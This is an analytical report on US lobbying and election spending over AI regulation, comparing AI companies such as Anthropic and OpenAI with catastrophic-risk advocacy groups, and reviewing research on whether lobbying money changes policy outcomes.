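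Some of Anthropic's conduct supports treating it as an advocate. It opposed the 2025 proposal to block state AI laws, which OpenAI and Google supported. It also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That gift is more than six times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in 2025. Public First Action's rival, the campaign group Leading the Future, favors lighter regulation, and its largest funders include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife.

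Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic is a risk advocate, because Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it too. Counting Anthropic as a risk advocate because of the signature would mean counting OpenAI and Google too, which would leave almost no industry to compare with the advocates.

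Anthropic's filings mostly resemble those of a company with products to sell. It reported lobbying on construction permits, copyright and defense procurement as well as AI safety. According to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), it hired Avenue Solutions, a lobbying firm with mostly health care clients, around the time it launched a health care product. Anthropic and OpenAI both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which Public Citizen found had hired lobbyists to press the White House on data centers.

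Anthropic's lobbying total belongs with industry in any comparison of overall spending. Counting it as risk advocacy would credit the risk groups with money spent lobbying on health care and procurement, and no one outside the company can separate out the share spent on safety. But in a comparison limited to the proposal to block state laws, Anthropic belongs with the opponents, whatever its reasons. Encode AI Corporation (2025) reported lobbying on the same provisions and probably opposed them too, though its filing doesn't state a position.

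### Public Citizen's 18 percent

Non-corporate clients accounted for 18 percent of lobbyist–client pairs, but they include unions and universities, so that figure doesn't measure the share of people lobbying for safety. The AFL-CIO, the NAACP, MIT and Yale all reported lobbying on AI in 2023. A university may want research grants, or a union protection against layoffs, without having any view on whether AI could escape human control.

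The 23 known pairs on the wide list equal about 2 percent of the 1,094 non-corporate pairs, or 0.4 percent of all 6,110. Even doubled, they would be less than 1 percent of the total. Corporate pairs outnumber non-corporate pairs by 5,016 to 1,094, or 4.6 to 1. Treating that ratio as industry's lead over safety advocates would understate its lead over the wide list by a factor of almost 50, based on the known pairs.

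The 82 percent corporate share doesn't measure opposition to regulation either. Bria AI, an Israeli company, would count as corporate even though it has endorsed a Senate bill that would let people sue AI companies for harm caused by their systems.

### The claim that industry drowns out safety advocates

Public Citizen made the strongest recent version of this claim in early 2026, when it wrote that as members of Congress discuss AI rules, "nearly all the voices they are hearing represent corporate interests". Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, linked the companies' political money to their push to block state AI laws and called the result "as pay-to-play as it gets". The Center for AI Policy, one of the core groups, wrote in an article that people working on AI safety had "nowhere near the financial capital" that major technology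 companies put into lobbying.

The filings support the claim about money. The groups on the core list spent less than a fifth of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent, and much less than the large companies probably spent on AI. An older estimate by Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute still fits fairly well. He put large technology companies' lead over civil society, including universities, at "five to one, ten to one" in Henshall's 2024 TIME article, which the forum user Espiritdescali reposted. He was talking about money, but the 4.6 to 1 in Public Citizen's count of pairs is close to the low end of his range. His estimate would be too low for the catastrophic-risk groups alone.

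The filings can't show whose voices members of Congress heard. "Nearly all", the Center for AI Policy's phrase, is a generous description of 82 percent, and that figure counts working relationships, not meetings. The filings also can't confirm the Center's claim that companies wanted to "block all mandatory safeguards", because the forms have no line for a position.

Another explanation for why Congress heard less about regulating the most advanced AI is the White House's support for the leading AI companies. Axios reported that in 2025 such talk was "largely drowned out by the White House's desire to see [the companies] succeed". Company lobbying may have encouraged that desire, but the president's support could have had the same effect on Congress even if companies had spent half as much.

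### The claim that risk advocates have outsized reach

The opposite claim is that a well-funded network of people worried about catastrophe has more access in Washington than its size would suggest. Press coverage in 2023 made this claim mostly about donors and the congressional fellows they paid for. In the closest recent version, David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of hiring staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to the Washington Examiner. He accused only one company, so evidence about his charge shows little about the nonprofits.

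Readers can check part of what Sacks said against the filings, which name Anthropic's registered lobbyists, though not all its policy staff, and should disclose which of those lobbyists worked in the Biden administration. The issues listed include AI safety and chip exports, but also construction permits, which are hard to describe as part of a Biden-era AI agenda.

The nonprofits' reported lobbying budgets are small by Washington standards. The core list's known total of $1.09 million is about what the Recording Industry Association of America alone paid outside lobbyists in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly twice that in the second quarter of 2026. A network could still be well funded but spend most of its money on research, fellowships or elections, which lobbying reports wouldn't show.

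Reach is harder to measure than funding. By mid-2026, the AI Policy Network employed two former members of Congress, who can probably get meetings that a larger team of junior lobbyists could not. At least one group could therefore plausibly have reach out of proportion to its funding. Testing this would require records of which offices agreed to meet the group's lobbyists and how often, along with the same records for company lobbyists.

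## What the filings leave out on each side

Much of what both sides do to influence Congress doesn't have to appear in LDA reports. The largest omission is election spending. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates, put more than $70 million of AI-related money into the 2026 midterms. The core list's known lobbying spending for all of 2025 was $1.09 million. Some of the smaller omissions mostly hide work by the risk groups and their donors, while others mostly hide work by companies.

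### Staff, volunteers and advisers

The LDA's 20 percent threshold for time spent on lobbying affects the two sides differently. For a company that already files reports, such as OpenAI, it leaves out only the names of some people who meet officials, but it can keep a small nonprofit out of the records altogether.

A group can easily stay under the limit. Suppose a briefing for a congressional office takes ten hours of staff time, including preparation. A hundred briefings a year would take 1,000 hours, or 250 a quarter. Split equally among three employees, that would be about 83 hours each, or 17 percent of a 500-hour working quarter. If they did no other lobbying, the group could brief a hundred offices without registering. Members' published calendars and groups' own announcements are the best places to look for such meetings, though many members don't publish calendars.

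A group can also be absent from the records because it spends little on lobbying. In its factsheet *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds*, the Alliance for Justice, which advises nonprofits on advocacy, describes an organization that has an active lobbyist but need not register because it spends only $10,400 in a quarter.

Volunteers don't count as lobbyists, because the LDA covers only people who are paid. If a group brings two hundred constituents to Washington for a lobby day, their meetings don't appear in the filings. This probably hides more activity by the risk groups than by AI companies, because the risk groups have supporters willing to give up a day. It is less clear how much of the organizers' own time counts. According to AFJ, coordinating with other people's lobbying is a lobbying activity, but encouraging the general public to get involved is not. Usually the only record of a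 lobby day is on the organizers' websites and social media, and the organizers supply the attendance figures themselves.

The filings also omit the names of paid advisers who plan strategy or write talking points but leave the meetings to others, because they aren't lobbyists. A registered organization should still include their fees in its total if the work was meant for use in lobbying contacts. The omission probably favors companies, which can afford more of these advisers, including former officials. Their advisers are also harder to identify, because companies file nothing like the tax returns in which nonprofits list their five highest-paid contractors above $100,000. Those returns are probably how the Future of Life Institute's $201,122 payment to Dentons became public.

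### ControlAI's briefings and messages

A briefing counts as a lobbying contact if the speaker asks a senator's aide for a bill, but not if the speaker explains how companies train AI models and nobody discusses legislation or policy. Both sides give educational briefings, and no public record shows which side gives more.

ControlAI says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the extinction risk from superintelligence and the need for a worldwide ban on developing it. Discussing the ban probably made most of these briefings lobbying contacts, because the LDA covers communications about legislative proposals and the US government's positions. Their cost therefore belongs in the reports of Control AI US, the group's American organization.

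ControlAI also says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages urging elected officials to support a ban. The LDA does not cover this kind of grassroots lobbying, and the people sending the messages are unpaid.

| Activity | ControlAI's count | What a quarterly LDA report can show |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings in Congress | More than 100 members and staff | Part of one dollar total; a tick for the House or Senate |
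| Constituents' messages | More than 195,000 | Nothing under Method A; part of the dollar total under the tax-law methods |
| Supportive lawmakers | More than 110 in the UK; no figure for Congress | Nothing |

The two sets of figures can't be matched quarter by quarter, because ControlAI publishes running totals and Control AI US reports dollars. The starting dates agree, since Control AI US probably registered between April and August 2025 and ControlAI dates its American briefings from the middle of that year. The dollar amounts could show whether spending rose as the campaign grew, but not how many briefings or messages the money paid for.

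ControlAI's counts are hard to compare even with each other. In a March 2026 post for the group, Andrea (2026) reported briefings with more than 90 US congressional offices, while the later figure of 100 counts members and staff. Two aides from the same office would count once in the first figure and twice in the second, so the difference doesn't show how many briefings took place in between. Andrea also counts 279 lawmakers separately from the American offices, which suggests that many of the American meetings were with aides.

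The number of messages is much larger than the number of people who sent them. According to Andrea, about 30,000 people in the US and the UK had sent 160,000 messages by January 2026, more than five each. An American who wrote once to each of their two senators and their representative would send three. If the average stayed the same, ControlAI's newer total of 195,000 messages would come from about 37,000 people. That total appears on ControlAI's page about its American work, but it may still include British messages, as the earlier one did.

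Both counts are plausible. ControlAI's software presumably logs each message, and 90 offices is about a sixth of the 535 in Congress, which one or two full-time employees could cover in a year. But no outsider is known to have audited the numbers, and ControlAI has a reason to present them well, since the March post invites donors to get in touch. They would be hard to check because Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so a researcher can't demand an office's calendar or mail log. The counts are good evidence that the campaign was active, though they are a poor measure of how many people in Congress paid attention to it.

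Groups on the industry side make similar claims. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that Build American AI spent at least $500,000 on advertisements to build a list of more than 500,000 supporters. That is about a dollar a name, so the size of the list may reflect the group's advertising budget more than public opinion.

### Advertising

The LDA doesn't treat mass media advertisements as lobbying contacts, even when they are about a bill, so a filer's LDA total can include their cost only if the filer uses one of the tax-law accounting methods.

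Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, ran advertisements asking New Jersey voters to call Representative Josh Gottheimer and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards", according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. In July 2026 the nonprofit announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. That budget is about 14 times the core list's known lobbying spending for 2025.

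Both sides advertise, but the known figures are too incomplete to show which spends more. Google and Meta publish libraries of political advertisements, and broadcasters keep public files on the political airtime they sell. These records would give a better estimate of advertising spending than the lobbying filings could.

### Testimony and think tanks

Testimony before a congressional committee and written statements for the hearing record are exempt, and time spent on them doesn't count toward the 20 percent threshold. This is the easiest gap to fill because committees publish their witness lists.

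Think-tank research is harder to trace. Publishing a paper is not a lobbying contact, and the research behind it counts as lobbying activity only if the researcher intended it for use in such a contact. A think-tank employee who sends a legislative proposal to congressional staff may be making a lobbying contact, but a few dozen emails won't take up the fifth of working time needed for the employee to count as a lobbyist.

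Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) describes contacts with Congress that did not necessarily require an LDA filing. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, wrote that he had shared a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that the plan was "not a RAND report". That September he testified about existential risks from AI before a Senate subcommittee, and Senator Mitt Romney said testimony by Alstott and others had underscored his fear of the technology.

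The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave RAND $15.5 million that spring for research on AI and biosecurity. It had earlier given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both institutions told Politico that donors don't control their findings. These grants are not lobbying budgets, and most of the money presumably paid for research that no lobbyist used.

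Technology money also reaches think tanks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who criticized Open Philanthropy's approach, compared its network with the one built by former Google executive Eric Schmidt. It is therefore unclear which side gains more from the exemption. Think tanks' donor lists and foundations' grant databases would help answer that question, but a donor list rarely shows which paper a company paid for.

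### Privately funded fellows in Congress

In 2023 Politico found that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying more than a dozen fellows to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a licensing plan.

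The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of congressional fellows. The Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't apply to the fellows' advice because they work for the congressional offices they advise, but other people's messages to them can be lobbying contacts.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document partly undercuts his reply. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said candidates didn't need to hold any particular worldview.

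Some placements also had little to do with regulating AI. Young's office said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on a law that funds chipmaking and research. Counting every fellow as an advocate for rules on catastrophic risk would overstate the network's reach.

This evidence suggests that, by omitting fellowships, the filings leave out more of the risk side's activity than the industry's. But the two sides aren't clearly separate, since Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other organizations, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund technology fellows. The programs' own lists of fellows are the best record, and any claim about Congress in 2026 would need a new count from them, because most fellowships last only a year or two.

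### Trade association dues

Association dues obscure more of the spending on the industry side, because companies don't report them separately and associations usually don't have to name the members that paid. The Data Center Coalition's filings, for example, don't show how much of its lobbying money came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Membership lists on associations' websites show who belongs, some companies voluntarily publish what they pay, and associations' tax returns add a little more information.

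### What nonprofit tax returns add

Most nonprofits file an annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service. Its Schedule C covers lobbying and election campaigns, but the information it contains depends on the type of organization.

Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code report their lobbying of federal, state and local governments. Those that have chosen to follow fixed spending limits report separate amounts for direct and grassroots lobbying. Other charities indicate whether they lobbied through volunteers, advertisements, mailings or rallies. A researcher could use these entries to find charities that lobby without registering under the LDA.

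Schedule C is less useful for 501(c)(4) social welfare groups, such as the AI Policy Network and Public First Action. They have to report election spending, but usually give a lobbying total only if they collect membership dues. Trade associations generally do report a lobbying total, but it includes state lobbying and election spending as well as federal lobbying, so it will often be higher than their LDA total.

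The main drawback of the tax returns is the delay. An organization whose year ends in December must file by mid-May but can extend the deadline to mid-November. Returns for 2025 could be filed as late as November 16, 2026, ten months after the last LDA report for that year, and the Internal Revenue Service often takes months more to publish them. Returns covering the midterms may not be filed until late 2027. Even then, the public copies won't name the groups' donors.

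### Estimates of unregistered lobbying

The best-known estimates of unregistered lobbying are more than ten years old and cover all subjects. Writing for the Sunlight Foundation, an open-government nonprofit, in 2013, the political scientist Timothy LaPira compared names from a commercial directory of Washington lobbyists with LDA registrations and concluded that there was about one unregistered lobbyist for every registered one. James Thurber of American University estimated that close to 100,000 people worked in lobbying, about eight times the number then registered. His figure rests more on expert judgment than on a count, and it probably includes strategists and public relations staff whom the LDA was never meant to cover.

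LaPira's ratio can't simply be applied to AI. Doubling the number of lobbyists on both sides would not change their relative size, so the comparison depends on whether one side registers less often than the other. A researcher could test this by collecting the names of policy staff from the websites of AI companies and risk groups, then checking how many appear in the filings. Some of the missing people would be writers or researchers who never contact Congress, so the number missing would be an upper limit on the unregistered lobbyists among those staff.

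### Election spending

Super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), not under the LDA, and lobbyists' contribution reports don't cover gifts to super PACs. Those reports should, however, include gifts from a company's own PAC. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes one such PAC, AnthroPAC, which gives employees' voluntary contributions directly to candidates.

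Most of the AI money came through two networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants a national AI law that overrides state ones and launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI president Greg Brockman, another of its largest donors, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

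Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Axios also reported that Leading the Future transferred $10 million to each of two affiliates in the second quarter. Adding up the receipts of all three committees would count that $20 million twice, so fundraising totals need the same care as lobbying totals.

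Public First Action runs the rival network, which includes three super PACs. The group said it had raised $80 million as of early summer (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). It doesn't disclose its donors, but Anthropic (2026) has announced giving it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Together, these gifts are about seven times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

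None of Anthropic's $40 million may be used to influence an election. News outlets widely assumed that the first gift would pay for campaign ads, until Anthropic disclosed the restriction in response to questions from Transformer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

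The restriction doesn't rule out lobbying, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) describes Public First Action as lobbying US officials. Part of Anthropic's money could therefore pay for lobbying under another organization's name. An LDA registration would have to identify Anthropic only if the company actively participated in that lobbying.

Chris Stewart, the former congressman who lobbies for the AI Policy Network, also co-founded Public First Action, whose super PACs spend money on House and Senate races. The network's LDA reports have no place to list that role.

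The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores. Bores co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to report safety incidents. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Published totals for the 2026 cycle vary because they count different things. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a Transformer database of FEC records, while Stan uses a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts money given rather than money spent.

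| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Curi | $48 million | Safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October |
| Sledge | $50.7 million | The two main networks, primaries only |
| Gage | $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs, to November 6 |
| Stan | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
| Campaign Legal Center | More than $180 million | Gifts from AI developers, executives and investors, to September |

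The last figure is the easiest to misuse. Campaign Legal Center describes the money as part of an effort to elect favored candidates, but it names Anthropic among the donors, so the total probably includes gifts that can't go toward elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a larger total of $250 million, but that includes the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs.

Gage's total is the most useful here because she divides it by side. Super PACs that favored regulation spent $44.4 million, and those aligned with the industry spent $27.9 million. So although the industry spent more on lobbying, it was outspent by about 1.6 to 1 in elections. The pro-regulation total includes spending by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, whose main concern is who controls AI rather than catastrophic risk.

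Leaving out election spending distorts the picture more for the pro-regulation side. That side's $44.4 million in election spending is about 41 times the core list's known lobbying for 2025, although the election figure covers a longer period and a broader coalition. The industry-aligned super PACs spent less than some of the companies together spend on lobbying. NPR's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, republished by Michigan Public, cites a combined lobbying total of $50.9 million in 2025 for OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia, across all issues.

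FEC records also have gaps. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

The networks' win rates are weak evidence of what their money achieved. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). In the general election, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. It lost all three competitive races it entered, including South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million. It finished with just over $20 million unspent.

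The Democrats Public First supported won and the Republicans it supported mostly lost, as would be expected from the Democratic landslide alone. The ten candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election also lost, but most were Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the landslide.

Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cited a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but larger shares named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

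Hashim was more confident about the effect on Congress. He expects members to fear industry super PACs less, and he suspects that Congress will pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing of the most powerful models, though President Trump would still have to sign it. White told NPR before the New York primary that these super PACs spend largely to send a message to other candidates. If she is right, a member could change position on an AI bill for fear of attack ads without ever meeting a lobbyist.

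## What research says about lobbying money and policy outcomes

Political scientists and economists have studied for decades whether lobbying money changes what Congress does, mostly on subjects other than AI. They have often found only a weak link between how much each side spends and which side wins. Lobbying may still have an effect that this comparison misses, because how much a group spends depends partly on how likely it is to win.

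### Why the bigger spender can lose

Suppose AI companies lobby on three bills. The chances below are invented, and in practice nobody can observe them.

| Bill | Companies' position | Their spending | Chance of passing without their lobbying | Chance with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Oppose | $5 million | 80% | 60% | Passes |
| Licensing | Oppose | $100,000 | 5% | 4% | Fails |
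| Research funding | Support | $2 million | 90% | 91% | Passes |

On the testing bill, the companies outspend a few nonprofits because the bill threatens them. It passes, even though their lobbying has its largest effect there, cutting the bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. The research bill they support is already likely to pass, so their $2 million looks more effective than it is. The licensing bill dies in committee, which leaves existing policy in place and produces no event to report.

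Lobbying helped the companies every time. But it would seem harmful to a researcher who knew only the spending and the results, because the companies lost where they spent the most and won where they spent the least.

### The 98-issue study

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) sampled organizations from lobbying reports, giving more weight to those that filed more, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to payments for clinical social workers. The study grouped the participants into 214 sides, each wanting a particular outcome, and followed the issues for about four years. Because the issues came from lobbyists' recent work rather than from votes, the sample includes many efforts that made no progress.

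Baumgartner and colleagues compared lobbying spending on 64 issues and found that the side that spent more got what it wanted 52 percent of the time. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

One reason is that rich and poor organizations are often on the same side. In a dispute over generic AIDS drugs for Africa, the drug industry's association, PhRMA, faced ACT UP, a protest group with no lobbyists. But PhRMA had few allies and ACT UP had many, so the gap in resources was far smaller between the sides than between the two organizations. Strong lobbying by one side also tends to draw strong opposition. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance in resources. The richer side won six of the seven where it was defending existing policy,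 but only five of the twelve where it wanted change.

Existing policy had the clearest advantage. After four years, nothing had changed on about six issues in ten. The 52 percent figure doesn't show this advantage because it combines sides that wanted change with sides that opposed it. When the researchers separated the two groups, money seemed to help both. The table shows their estimates of each side's chance of success after two years, with other factors held constant.

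| Side | Condition | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Defending existing policy | Fewer resources than most, relative to opponents | 76% |
| Defending existing policy | More resources than most | 94% |
| Seeking change | Fewer resources than most | 17% |
| Seeking change | More resources than most | 32% |
| Defending existing policy | Administration not pushing for change | 88% |
| Defending existing policy | Administration pushing for change | 29% |

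"Fewer" and "more" mean the 20th and 80th percentiles. The White House's position made a much larger difference than money did. These are correlations, and they can't show how much earlier lobbying shaped the policies each side was defending or attacking. An industry's lobbying can look ineffective today because the industry won favorable rules ten years ago and has little left to ask for.

### Small effects on valuable policies

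*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) tries to estimate the effect of lobbying itself, using 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008. It tracks policies instead of bills because Congress often moves a provision from one bill to another. For example, a solar tax credit first appeared in an energy bill that failed, then became law as part of the financial industry bailout.

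The raw figures show why a simple comparison would mislead:

| Which industry coalitions lobbied | Policies | Share that became law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 0% |
| Supporters only | 225 | 8.4% |
| Opponents only | 68 | 4.4% |
| Both | 167 | 13.8% |

Policies that both supporters and opponents lobbied on passed more often than those that only supporters lobbied on. This is probably because both sides lobbied on policies that already had a real chance of passing.

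To correct for this, Kang built a mathematical model of four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy. Each coalition decides whether to lobby on a policy and how much to spend, based on the policy's initial chance of passing, its value to each coalition, and what the others do. Because lobbying reports don't divide spending by policy, Kang assumed that each coalition keeps spending until another dollar would bring only a dollar in expected benefit.

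Lobbying has a very small estimated effect on whether a policy becomes law. A coalition lobbying alone would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance of becoming law by 1.2 percentage points. Yet the average return on lobbying was between 137 and 152 percent, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition. A 1.2-point increase in the chance of gaining $500 million is worth $6 million.

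These returns depend on the assumption that coalitions spend rationally, and they don't measure what a nonprofit's lobbying achieves. Kang left environmental groups out of the model because they spent only $35.2 million, about 6 percent of what the energy industry spent. The model also assumes that a coalition's first dollars have more effect than its later ones. If that is true of AI lobbying, the catastrophic-risk groups get more effect per dollar than the large companies, but Kang didn't test this assumption on small groups.

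Kang's estimate in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* covers only policies that a member of Congress had already introduced. Kang acknowledged that interest groups might also keep policies off the agenda, and left the groups' effect on the content of bills to future research.

### Connections, expertise and access

There is better causal evidence about what clients pay lobbyists for. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 percent. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and larger if the senator had been senior or had held powerful committee posts. The lost connection is the likely cause, because a senator's departure doesn't reduce what a lobbyist knows about a subject.

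The result shows that clients value connections, but not that connections change laws, and the lobbyists themselves may get most of the benefit. It is a reason to check how current the connections of ARI's lobbyists are, because two of them had worked for Joe Manchin, who left the Senate in January 2025.

Lobbyists offer expertise as well as connections. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) found that when politicians moved to new committees, lobbyists connected to them followed, even though the committees handled different subjects. It also identified a group of experts whom politicians of both parties listened to. Connections raised lobbyists' pay more consistently than expertise did. A technical nonprofit could therefore get a hearing from both parties, though clients generally seem more willing to pay for connections.

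Donations can help get a meeting too. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. Everyone who wanted to attend had donated to campaigns, but the organization told only some of the offices, chosen at random. According to a news report quoted by Election Law Blog, 12.5 percent of offices that knew the visitors were donors offered a meeting with the member of Congress or chief of staff, compared with 2.4 percent of those that thought the visitors were ordinary constituents.

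Random assignment rules out the usual objection that donors differ from other people in ways that win them meetings. But these percentages represent only about three and eight offices, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. Kalla and Broockman suggested in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network that large donors must get meetings even more easily, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The experiment also didn't measure whether legislators changed a vote.

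The advantage may not extend to every kind of request. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to cities in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. The two results are compatible because officials have a legal duty to answer a records request, whereas a member of Congress can decide whom to meet.

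### Lobbying as help for legislators who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already support them, which is hard to explain if their aim is to buy or change votes. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explained it by treating lobbying as free labor for legislators. Legislators care about many issues but have too little staff time for all of them. Lobbyists specialize in a few and can provide research, draft amendments, or find out how other members plan to vote, which lets legislators do more of what they already wanted to do.

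A simple version of the theory shows why lobbyists prefer their strongest allies. Suppose an office has 40 staff hours a week and spends four of them on AI. A lobbyist gives it four hours of AI research. If the office keeps its priorities in the same proportions, AI gets 4.4 of the 44 hours now available. The other 3.6 hours the lobbyist added go to other issues. In an office that already spent half its time on AI, the same four hours of research would raise AI work from 20 hours to 22, five times the increase in the first office.

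Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying is closer to a matching grant, in which the office must contribute some of its own time. If the lobbyist matches every staff hour spent on AI, the first office's four hours produce eight hours of work. For example, a lobbyist might bring an idea for an amendment, and an interested legislator would have an aide drop other work to help write it.

The theory predicts that lobbyists will avoid opponents, because free research is no use to a legislator who wants the opposite result. They will seldom approach uncommitted members, who might waste the help, and will favor allies who can get more done, such as committee leaders. The theory also predicts that groups with no money for campaigns will still get access to sympathetic offices if their research is useful. The older idea that lobbyists trade contributions for votes does not easily explain why legislators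 meet with such groups.

Under this theory, a legislator's vote for a group's position is weak evidence of the group's influence, since the legislator probably already agreed. A better measure would be whether the legislator did more on the issue, such as offering amendments or building support among colleagues, than they would have done without the group's help. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, but consider the conditions for it fairly uncommon.

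### Newer research using the filings

Researchers can now study far more lobbying than the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed. LobbyView, a public database created by the MIT political scientist In Song Kim, had 1.2 million lobbying records at its launch, according to Dizikes in *3 Questions*. Its records go back to 1999. *Measuring the dynamical evolution of the United States lobbying network* (2025) describes the work behind it, including extracting bill numbers from filers' free-text descriptions of their lobbying.

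LobbyView makes it easier to find who lobbied on a bill, but LDA forms don't record which side they were on. Kim and colleagues (2025) used language models and other machine-learning methods to estimate interest groups' positions on bills from 2009 to 2022. For bills that became law, support peaked after a chamber had approved them and again at enactment. Bills that drew more opposition were more likely to fail. Support could have helped the bills advance, but groups could also have joined once a bill looked likely to pass, as the companies did with the research bill in the invented example. The positions are estimates, so anyone using them for a particular bill should check them against public statements.

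Researchers can also misread a company's absence from the filings. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) combines lobbying data with companies' public statements and donations. Of 836 companies, 185 had filed no lobbying report since 2008, and the paper infers that they spent no more than the registration thresholds. They may have spent more, because the 20 percent test can keep a company's in-house lobbying out of the filings however much it spends.

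No published study appears to have estimated the effect of AI lobbying on what Congress passes. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* reports that the number of data center lobbyists grew by about 500 percent in three years, but the construction boom and local opposition to it could have caused that growth. The same gap exists in research on lobbying generally. Bombardini and Trebbi's *Empirical Models of Lobbying* called the effect on policy one of the field's main unresolved problems. As late as 2026, the political scientist Alex Garlick wrote in *Behind closed doors* that little is known about how interest groups influence legislation.

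### What this predicts for the catastrophic-risk groups

The spending gap between the risk groups and AI companies is a poor guide to who will win on a particular bill, because the full coalition on each side matters more. If unions, children's safety groups or Anthropic join the risk groups, their side could have far more resources than the core list. If the risk groups face the whole industry alone, the fight would resemble the 19 lopsided issues in the 98-issue study, where rich defenders of existing policy almost always won.

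Advocates' chances should also depend on whether they want to change policy or keep it. A group asking for mandatory testing of AI models needs Congress to pass a new law, while a group opposing federal preemption of state AI laws is defending existing policy, since states can already pass such laws. Defending existing policy is normally much easier, but the sides doing so did worst when the White House wanted change, and the Trump administration has favored preemption. A win against preemption would therefore be weak evidence that the same group could get a testing law passed.

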